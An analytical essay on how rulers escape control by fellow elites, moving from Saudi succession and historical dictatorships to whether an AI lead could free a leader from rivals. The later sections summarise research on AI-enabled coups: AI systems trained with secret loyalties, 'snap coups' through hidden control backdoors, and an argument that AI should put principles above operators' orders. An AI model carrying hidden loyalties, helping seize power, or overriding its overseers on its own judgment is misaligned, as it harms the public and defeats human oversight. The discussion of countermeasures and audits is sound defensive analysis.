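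### What limits remain

Most scholars agree that rule by family consensus has ended, though they date the change differently. The historian Bernard Haykel saw Mohammed bin Salman's appointment as crown prince in June 2017 as completing a process that began when his father, Salman, took the throne, and in *Saudi Arabia's Game of Thrones* (2017) he called it a return to the founder's absolute monarchy. Arab Reform Initiative's *Mohammed Bin Salman* dates the serious push for personal power only from that month. Steinberg, writing nearly nine years later, concludes that the crown prince fully controls the country's politics and that no remaining opposition can threaten him.

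An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *Game of Thobes* accepted that the old system was ending but thought the new one would be more brittle. This follows from Herb's theory that relatives throughout the government protect the monarchy as well as restrain the monarch. Around 2019, the Asan Institute was more confident that the family would handle future contests, since it had already survived so many. The family may keep its hold on the country, but that doesn't mean its other branches will recover a share of power.

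Some of Mohammed bin Salman's relatives still hold important offices. His brother Khalid is defense minister, and his half-brother Abdulaziz is energy minister. In August 2026, King Salman put Abdulaziz in charge of the government's procurement authority, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). These posts could give the brothers their own followings. But power is now concentrated within one branch of the family, and neither brother has publicly used his office to oppose the crown prince.

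King Salman could in theory dismiss his son by decree, as he dismissed two earlier crown princes. Salman's death would end that risk for Mohammed bin Salman, but he would also lose the king whose authority backed every step of his rise. The Allegiance Council would then have to call for allegiance to him as king, and he would have 30 days to get a new crown prince chosen.

On the day Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince in 2017, King Salman amended Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) so that, once the founder's sons have stopped ruling, the king and crown prince can't descend from the same son. The rule did not affect Salman and Mohammed because Salman is one of the founder's sons. But as king, Mohammed could not legally choose one of his own sons or brothers as crown prince and would have to choose someone from another branch of the family.

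According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the amendment may have been meant to reassure the rest of the family, but the next king could change it by decree. If he does, every prince will see him break a promise that affects their sons. The council could reject his candidate, but only at a meeting he had allowed, and its members would need someone with soldiers to defend their choice. If he keeps the rule, much will depend on whether the new crown prince is also given command of an armed force, since the title did not protect Mohammed bin Nayef in 2017.

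## What happens after a leader escapes his colleagues' control?

Mohammed bin Salman's relatives seem to have lost any means of removing him. A leader in that position can still lose power through death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion. But these dangers don't make him keep his promises to his colleagues, as their threats once did. Strong colleagues may punish him soon after he breaks a promise, while an uprising may come thirty years later or not at all.

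### How established leaders lose office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied the 181 leaders who ran authoritarian regimes other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Of the personalist leaders who left power after at least twenty years, 40 percent died in office, protests removed 20 percent and civil wars removed 13 percent. Coups removed only 10 percent of all leaders who had ruled that long, and a smaller share of the personalist ones.

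The percentages may rest on very few cases. They would fit a group of just 15 leaders, of whom six died in office, three fell to protests and two to civil wars. Age also explains some of the deaths. Still, coups were rare, as Svolik's theory predicts for established autocrats.

Joseph Stalin had a stroke in March 1953 and died four days later. His guards, afraid to disturb him, left him alone for most of the first day, and his longtime doctor was in prison. Muammar Qaddafi had ruled Libya for 41 years when protests began in February 2011. Ministers and army units defected, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. Saddam Hussein survived defeat in Kuwait in 1991 and the uprisings that followed, but an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003.

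A leader who has escaped his allies' control may become vulnerable to them again during a mass uprising, because soldiers and police have to decide whether to protect him. In Boix and Svolik's model, an uprising would raise the amount of power he needs to survive. Officers also all see at the same time that he is in trouble, which makes it easier for them to desert him together.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that elites had generally agreed on using repression in regimes where longtime leaders died in office. Islam Karimov's forces, for example, violently suppressed protests in the Uzbek city of Andijan in 2005. When leaders fell, important people had often defected first. In Burkina Faso, several of Blaise Compaoré's supporters left him in 2010, four years before protests forced him out. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz sometimes infer agreement from the absence of visible discontent, and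 elites may have been silent out of fear.

### How often democracy follows

| Leaders who left office | Cases in which democracy followed |
|---|---|
| In power for less than 20 years | 48% |
| In power for 20 years or more | 24% |
| Personalist, in power for 20 years or more | 20% |
| Personalist, in power for 20 years or more, aged 65 or older | 8% |

Democracy rarely follows longtime leaders, partly because their regimes often outlive them. In the second group, the same regime continued in 45 percent of cases and a new dictatorship replaced it in 31 percent. Democracy replaced about 44 percent of the regimes that fell.

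Personalist regimes also tend to end violently or under threat of force. Geddes, Wright and Frantz find in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010. Across all types of dictatorship, fewer than one in five such breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those brought about by elections or rule changes by insiders.

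Personalist regimes were the least likely type to democratize, but these figures can't show why. One-man rule may destroy the parties and civic groups that a democracy needs, or a country that already lacked them may have been easier for one man to dominate.

### Why advice gets worse

Subordinates who depend on a leader have more reason to hide bad news from him than colleagues who can remove him, and once they start, it is hard to stop. An official who has exaggerated the harvest for three years can't report the true figure without appearing to have presided over a sudden collapse. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2024) builds a mathematical model on this idea, in which the leader gradually loses control while thinking things are going fairly well. This result depends heavily on the assumption that advisers' lies never shrink.

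Leaders may also choose bad advisers deliberately. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains how this can happen in a "degenerate autocracy", where repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

In their model, a leader is sometimes vulnerable to a challenger. He can save himself by adopting a safe but costly policy, and he relies on an adviser to tell him when he needs it. The adviser can warn him, or hide the danger in the hope of a reward from the challenger. An adviser who sees signs of danger betrays the leader if

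*R > w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)*,

where *R* is the challenger's reward, *w* is the adviser's pay for loyalty, *π* is the punishment for a failed betrayal, *q* is the chance that the leader is vulnerable, and *θ* is the chance that the adviser reads the situation correctly.

Competence makes betrayal safer, because a good judge who sees signs of danger can be fairly sure that the leader will fall unless someone warns him. A poor judge may be mistaken, so he has more reason to stay loyal. The table gives an invented example with *q* = 0.25, *w* = 1 and *π* = 3. The leader doesn't know how much the challenger will offer, but the offer follows an exponential distribution with an average of 3, so small rewards are more likely than large ones.

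| | Weaker adviser | Better adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading the situation correctly, *θ* | 75% | 90% |
| His confidence that the danger is real when he sees signs of it | 50% | 75% |
| Reward above which he betrays the leader | 5 | 2.3 |
| Chance that he hides signs of danger | 19% | 46% |
| Leader's chance of losing power | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Chance that the leader adopts the costly policy | 30% | 16% |

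The better adviser spares the leader many unnecessary precautions but betrays him more often. Suppose losing power would be 4.2 times as bad for the leader as adopting the safe policy. He then does slightly better with the better adviser. If losing power would be 6 times as bad, perhaps because his successor would kill him, he does better with the weaker one.

Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a leader. If he kills a defeated rival, he may face no challenger for a while, but he also gains a reputation for killing. Whoever overthrows him later will probably kill him too, because he would be dangerous if he returned. The leader therefore has little to lose by killing again, and more reason to choose loyal but incompetent advisers.

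Under some conditions, leaders in the model avoid this cycle by sparing their rivals, because they expect to be spared in turn. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once, so their successors must have spared them.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin apply the theory to Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Over about 25 years in power, he came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it.

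The paper is meant to explain why such regimes make very costly mistakes, not to offer a theory of war. It attributes the invasion to bad advice rather than betrayal. That explanation goes beyond the model. In the example above, the weaker adviser lowers the leader's risk of losing power. But if the leader asks the same man whether a neighboring country will fight back, the leader will get the wrong answer 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, even if the adviser has no reason to lie.

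The theory fits what outsiders know about Putin's circle, but the paper doesn't test it against other explanations. American officials had more freedom to speak, yet they also thought that Kyiv might fall within days. Groups of leaders can make disastrous decisions too. A junta ordered Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which is one of the paper's own examples of such a decision.

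### Are personalist leaders more likely to start wars?

Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader accountable for his foreign policy. She developed the argument in a book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Reiter, Downes and colleagues summarize and criticize its findings in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016). Weeks found that personalist leaders started more military disputes than democracies did, were more likely to lose wars, and were more likely to stay in power after a defeat. She also found that civilian regimes whose leaders answered to other elites started disputes about as rarely as democracies.

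Weeks argues that personalist leaders can gamble on war because nobody at home can punish them for losing. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, objects that fear of colleagues can also cause wars. For example, a leader may face a 60 percent chance of being overthrown if he keeps the peace. If victory would make him safe and defeat would certainly end his rule, starting a war he has an even chance of winning lowers that risk to 50 percent.

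Goemans thinks something like this happened in Argentina, where the navy commander, Jorge Anaya, had backed General Leopoldo Galtieri for president on condition that he act on the Falklands. Weeks doubts that Galtieri feared punishment, because few of his recent predecessors had been punished. But by Goemans's count, about 38 percent of the South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982 lost it irregularly, and 76 percent of those faced exile, prison or death.

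Alexander Downes adds that elites may want war more than the leader does. In 1931, Japanese officers started a war in Manchuria against their prime minister's orders, and the civilian government couldn't stop them. Powerful colleagues are therefore likely to keep a leader out of wars only if they want to avoid war themselves. The evidence that personalist regimes are more warlike is stronger than the evidence that a lack of accountability is the reason.

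### Why leaders rarely give power back

A leader could restore his colleagues' power, but he would then depend on them for his safety. Geddes and colleagues find that 69 percent of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed the collapse of a personalist regime, 64 percent of leaders faced one of these fates.

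The leader now faces the commitment problem his allies once faced. His successors may promise him immunity, but he has usually weakened any party or army that could make them keep the promise. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why personalist leaders seldom negotiate their departure.

Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to give up power gradually. He left the presidency in 2019 after 29 years but kept control behind the scenes as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, forced him out of that post and had some of his most powerful associates arrested. Many observers had speculated that Putin saw Kazakhstan as a model for his own succession.

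Some reversals do begin while a leader is in office, such as Mao's temporary loss of influence after the Great Leap Forward. A leader's illness may also weaken his hold. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that supporters become less loyal when they think a leader is dying, because he won't be there to pay them. The leader may then liberalize to win wider support and leave most of the burden to his successor. Their statistical results support the theory, but they also find that leaders who mainly fear a coup narrow their coalitions instead, so illness won't necessarily help the elites regain their share of power.

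### The return to collective leadership after Stalin

Stalin's colleagues began dividing his power on the evening of March 5, 1953, about an hour before he died. They cut the party's Presidium, which he had enlarged the previous autumn, to ten members. They also restored Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, whom he had pushed out of his inner circle. Georgy Malenkov became head of government but gave up his post in the party Secretariat nine days later, which left Nikita Khrushchev as the Secretariat's leading figure.

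In June, they arrested the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, with the help of army officers, and he was shot in December. After that, leaders who lost power struggles generally kept their lives. Malenkov had to resign as head of government in 1955 but stayed in the Presidium for two more years, and Khrushchev received a pension after his removal in 1964.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a cycle of repression can end when a leader with a violent record dies and neither of the new rivals has such a record. The Soviet case fits only partly, because Stalin's heirs had helped carry out his terror. But they had also spent years fearing they would be its next victims, which gave them a strong reason to make losing a power struggle less dangerous.

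### When a leader dies in office

A dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that among 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, the regime lasted through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. The researchers add in Good Authority that coups occurred in 6 percent of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32 percent when leaders left by other means.

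A leader can die of a heart attack at any time, whereas other exits often happen because a regime is already in trouble. Elites also share an interest in quickly finding a successor who will protect their privileges. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) therefore cautions against expecting the deaths of aging dictators to lead to change.

The average may understate the risk in the most personal regimes, because the 79 cases include leaders with strong parties behind them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands, as Sékou Touré had in Guinea.

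A new leader usually needs allies at first and has had little time to weaken them, so elites have a better chance to bargain than they had under his predecessor. Soviet leaders used that chance after Stalin died, and Chinese leaders did after Mao died. But a regime can survive without returning to power-sharing. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un inherited power when his father died in December 2011, and two years later he had his uncle Jang Song-thaek, one of the regime's most powerful men, executed.

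## Would a lead in AI free its holder from other elites?

Kim Jong-un could have his uncle killed, but he still needed people to make the arrest, guard the prisons and command the army. Advanced AI might eventually replace many of the soldiers, officials and experts a leader depends on. This is easy to confuse with a separate claim, that if several members of an elite all have AI, one with a large capability lead, meaning AI systems far better than his rivals', could stop being constrained by those rivals.

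Either claim could be true without the other. A leader could have an army of obedient machines but no lead over his generals, because their machines are just as good. Or he could have the best AI in the country and still need thousands of people to fly his aircraft and run his ministries.

### Machines in place of allies

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) cite Svolik for the point that even dictators rely on others, and argue that AI could end this reliance by replacing those people. The systems they describe would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies.

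A head of state might openly demand that AI systems obey him. In one scenario, a country under threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The head of an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves.

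Human soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in a coup, and officials sometimes resign or leak documents. A leader has to win such people over with money, fear or belief. Machines trained to obey him would remove that need, and he could then replace even the people who had helped him take power.

The holder of the lead might not have to replace everyone first. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that secret control of 10 percent of a country's military systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This follows Singh's account of coups, in which a minority can win if everyone else expects it to.

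*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments without anyone plotting to seize power. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. AI systems that a government can control don't build followings or challenge a ruler on principle. The paper compares the result to oil states that don't need their citizens' taxes.

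They focus mainly on what happens to ordinary citizens. Ten ministers who shared control of an automated army could leave the public powerless and still restrain one another. The argument therefore accounts for how a regime might stop needing soldiers, but not for who within the regime would gain.

Neither work uses Boix and Svolik's model of rebellion, but the model can easily include machines that replace allies. The leader who holds 0.3 of the power and needs 0.7 to rule gets the other 0.4 from his allies. If machines he controls do half of his allies' work, his own share rises to 0.5, and his chance of being overthrown if he cheats the allies falls from 50 to 40 percent. If the machines do all of that work, he no longer needs allies.

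This assumes that the leader controls the machines. If each general commands his own drones, the leader gains nothing, and the generals may even become better partners. Unlike Benin's officers, a general with obedient drones wouldn't have to worry about unruly subordinates, so his threats and promises would both be more credible.

### A lead over rivals who also have AI

Suppose the defense minister, the intelligence chief and the head of the largest AI company all have capable systems, but the president's are much better. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a gap might arise. Once AI outperforms people at AI research, the leading project could improve its systems much faster than its rivals could. Whoever controlled that project might design new weapons or hack into the army's robots before anyone else could respond.

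*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a country with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop everyone else's AI programs.

These arguments are mainly about coups and about rivalry between countries or companies. The right-hand column of the table shows the further steps needed to apply them to a bargain within a ruling coalition.

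| Part of the power-sharing models | What AI writers argue | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's own share of power | Loyal AI systems could do his allies' work, and better AI could give him new weapons | His share grows even though his allies have AI too |
| The cost of failed resistance | AI could make it much cheaper to watch and target opponents | Allies who join a failed plot are more likely to face punishment |
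| What rivals can observe | A small group could build weapons or plant secret loyalties without others noticing | Allies miss the steps by which the leader escapes their control |
| The physical limit on the leader's power | A temporary lead could become permanent dominance | A leader could gain more power over his own coalition than was possible before |

Suppose that, in Boix and Svolik's model, an AI lead raises the leader's share of power from 0.3 to 0.5 and triples the expected punishment for failed rebels. With the other numbers unchanged, his chance of overthrow if he cheats falls from 50 to 35 percent, and the lowest discount factor at which he keeps his promise rises from 0.40 to 0.73. Cheating is still risky, because the regime may turn out to be weak for reasons unrelated to AI.

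In the earlier example from Luo's model, if AI raised the physical limit on the leader's power from 0.5 to 0.7, conflict would replace peace. If it raised the limit to 0.9, peace would return, but his allies would almost never receive anything. A moderate lead in AI could therefore be the most likely to cause a war within the elite, while an overwhelming one could end the bargain without a war.

A lead in AI over each rival separately may not be enough to free a leader from other elites. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, weaker colleagues can remove a leader by combining their power. AI capabilities may not add up in the same way. If three weaker systems all miss the same flaw in a piece of software, running them together won't find it, and a better system might. But three rivals could also pool their computing power and run many more copies of their systems. The size of the lead needed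 depends heavily on which effect is stronger, and nobody has measured this for a struggle over political power.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asks why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson replies that if the plotters have exclusive access to the best systems, their opponents' AI will be worse. If the plotter is a head of state, his opponents may have equally good AI but no authority to install it in the army's robots, so they could use it for advice but not to command the robots. A president could therefore gain a great deal from controlling the machines even if he had no capability lead.

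### How long do leads last?

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A private company thus decided who could use an important new capability to defend themselves.

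Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9, only about two months after it had restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. But its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything that Anthropic's own staff could use.

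Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private models by some months. One of the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test even after Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Its predecessor scored 33 percent.

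Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how quickly its holder can use it. Mohammed bin Salman took almost three years to gain control of all the main Saudi armed forces, long enough for his relatives to have caught up with such a lead. A coup can be over in days, so a lead of a few months could last long enough to carry one out.

Leads may also grow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

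Suppose a company starts three months ahead of a rival and then progresses twice as fast. After a year, the rival would need another 15 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position. If the leader progressed only 1.4 times as fast, the gap would be about eight months. Other AI companies can also use AI in their research, so the rival could speed up too. If it sped up as much as the leader, the gap wouldn't widen.

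Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if each improvement in AI sped up the next. A simple extrapolation then predicts superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, but if it is even roughly right, a lead of a few months could matter much more.

### What rivals can see

AI companies' rivals, like the allies in Svolik's model, have far from complete information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers move faster.

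Even Anthropic's own estimates of its progress differed in public and in private. In August 2026, it said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup in the private version and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between the public and private versions is small, but it concerns progress that a rival would want to know about.

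*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a more worrying possibility, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a new system that their company has not released. Without effective oversight, they could use it to gain power while outsiders still judged the company by its older products. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so testing may not fully solve this problem.

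Anthropic did, however, let METR's staff study private data and interview employees over 11 weeks. Few dictators have given their generals such access to their plans. Secrecy about AI is therefore partly a choice, and laws or contracts could change it.

### New people to depend on

AI might also make its owner dependent on new people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) starts from Svolik's observation that rulers need and fear the people who carry out repression. It argues that AI increases what a state can do but leaves its rulers dependent on the AI agents and the companies that provide them. For example, a leader who replaces his colonels with a rented AI system gives the company that owns it some of the power the colonels had.

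The company in turn needs chips, electricity and people to repair its equipment. Each supplier could constrain the leader by stopping work, much as local officials constrained Charles I when they stopped collecting ship money. A power cut could stop a data center within hours, but a refusal to sell new chips might not matter for years, because the existing chips would keep running.

Davidson and colleagues describe how a company might escape this dependence. Its AI would first automate research, then the building of factories and robots, until the company had its own industrial base and could make weapons without outside workers. This would take far more than a good model, and suppliers would probably have time to notice. A government that saw the factories going up could intervene, but in the scenario it acts too late.

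AI systems might also refuse to obey a leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligent system should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Such a system could restrain a leader, but the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and he could use AI to build a legal case for his orders. He might also have a version built without these principles.

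Disobedience would be more dangerous if the machines had aims of their own. In the AXRP interview, Filan argues that anyone who can build an AI with a secret loyalty should worry that it is secretly disloyal to him too. He says even a one in 20 chance of this might deter a company head with an already comfortable life. Davidson is not convinced, because a company willing to sell the system has already accepted most of that risk. But he agrees that a plotter would want to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control of it could hold him back.

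Davidson also doubts that one company could easily control an automated army. A real automated army would contain hundreds of AI systems that interact in complicated ways, and the military would be looking for foreign spies and hidden flaws. Armies already take such precautions, so this is one of the stronger reasons to doubt that a company could secretly prepare a coup. These obstacles would offer less protection against a president who takes control of the army's systems openly.

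If a leader did succeed, he would still depend on the people who maintain his machines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which an engineer or hacker inserts a hidden way to take control. Unlike a general planning a coup, an engineer with the right access might not need to recruit anyone. A few technicians could therefore overthrow a leader who no longer needs a large ruling coalition.

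### Companies, governments and ruling coalitions

AI companies also operate under governments that have armies, courts and police. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can punish even a leading company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label two to one in September 2026.

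The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is close to the problem that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes. The courts also gave the company some protection, as a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

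The dispute is evidence that better AI does not yet free a company from the state. It is weaker evidence about a future in which a company's systems run the army. It also points to a different danger, that a government strong enough to restrain AI companies may be able to take their best systems for itself.

The models of power-sharing don't apply directly to a race between companies or countries, because the rivals don't belong to a ruling coalition. A rival company's chief executive has not helped put the leading company in charge, and the leading company has not promised him a share of anything. Rival states are even less like coalition allies. Competition with them may limit a leader, but it may also help him persuade colleagues that slowing him down is too dangerous.

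They fit better where people already govern together. A dictator and his security chiefs might each acquire AI, or senior officials might jointly run a national AI project. The people who carry out an AI-enabled coup would also face the problem of sharing power afterward. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says autocracies such as China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders have already taken many of the necessary steps. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but calls the number "very made up".

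### Sharing access to AI

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. How much this would restrain a leader depends on how the systems are shared. Suppose a president lets his defense minister use his most capable AI over a government network. This is a spoils transfer, which benefits the minister but doesn't protect him, because the president can cut off access as soon as they quarrel. If the minister has his own copy, on computers guarded by his own people, the president takes a real risk by breaking the bargain.

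*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same problem between states. It examines proposed devices that would make AI chips follow agreed rules. With these devices, a state could give others a copy of a model to use privately, and could not later take it back. But it would be technically difficult to force a state to share without a trusted third party to hold the model, so states would probably have to enforce sharing by other means.

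States might also agree to keep their armed forces near their present size. In Luo's terms, this would lower the physical limit on what a leader could gain from better AI. Such an agreement would work less well if AI increased military power without new equipment, for example by making hacking more effective.

Sharing AI has the same drawback as giving allies troops, because the recipients may use it to attack. Copies of a dangerous system could also reach criminals or foreign enemies. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest different rules for different capabilities. They would share tools for planning and strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems, and put weapons research under several government bodies without spreading it further.

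Control over automated weapons could be divided too. They propose that the military buy AI from several companies and that no one person command enough machines to stage a coup. In the interview, Davidson gives the example of a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to block every way of recovering control. Suppose a court, a parliament and a defense ministry each have a switch that stops the army's drones. If all three switches depend on one company's network, whoever controls that company can disable them all.

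Dividing control doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems that governments use for purposes such as surveillance and policing, in countries ranging from the United States to China. Centralized systems often escaped formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions. But where several organizations shared a system, responsibility was so scattered that it was hard to hold anyone to account. This resembles the free riding that stops ministers from confronting a dictator.

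For similar reasons, Davidson and colleagues oppose combining AI development in one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might improve security and reduce dangerous competition, but it could also have such a large lead that no equally capable outsider could check its systems for secret loyalties. In the interview, Davidson says that a very carefully designed project could be safer than the present arrangement, in which companies face few constraints, but that regulating several projects would probably be safer still.

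### Oversight and the power to enforce it

Davidson and colleagues also want outside auditors to examine AI systems, their training data and records of how people use them. Like a council in Boix and Svolik's model, auditors could show everyone whether the leader has broken the rules. But an auditor who finds a secret loyalty in an AI system needs a court, a government or a rival powerful enough to act on it.

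Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could remove many of these protections on his way to power. They think the protections would still help, because some people might seize power only if given an easy opportunity, and other powerful groups would resist losing rights they already had. They also argue that a government can't change the terms of its contracts with AI companies on its own. The Pentagon dispute seems to weaken that last argument, because the government refused the terms and penalized the company that asked for them.

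The best time to agree on limits is probably before anyone knows who will be ahead. Davidson and colleagues point out that even powerful people have reason to support protections if someone else might seize power. This fits Meng's finding that leaders accept constraints when they are weak. Once someone has a large lead, he has less reason to keep the agreement, so it would probably be safer if his rivals already had their own copies of the AI and the computers to run them.
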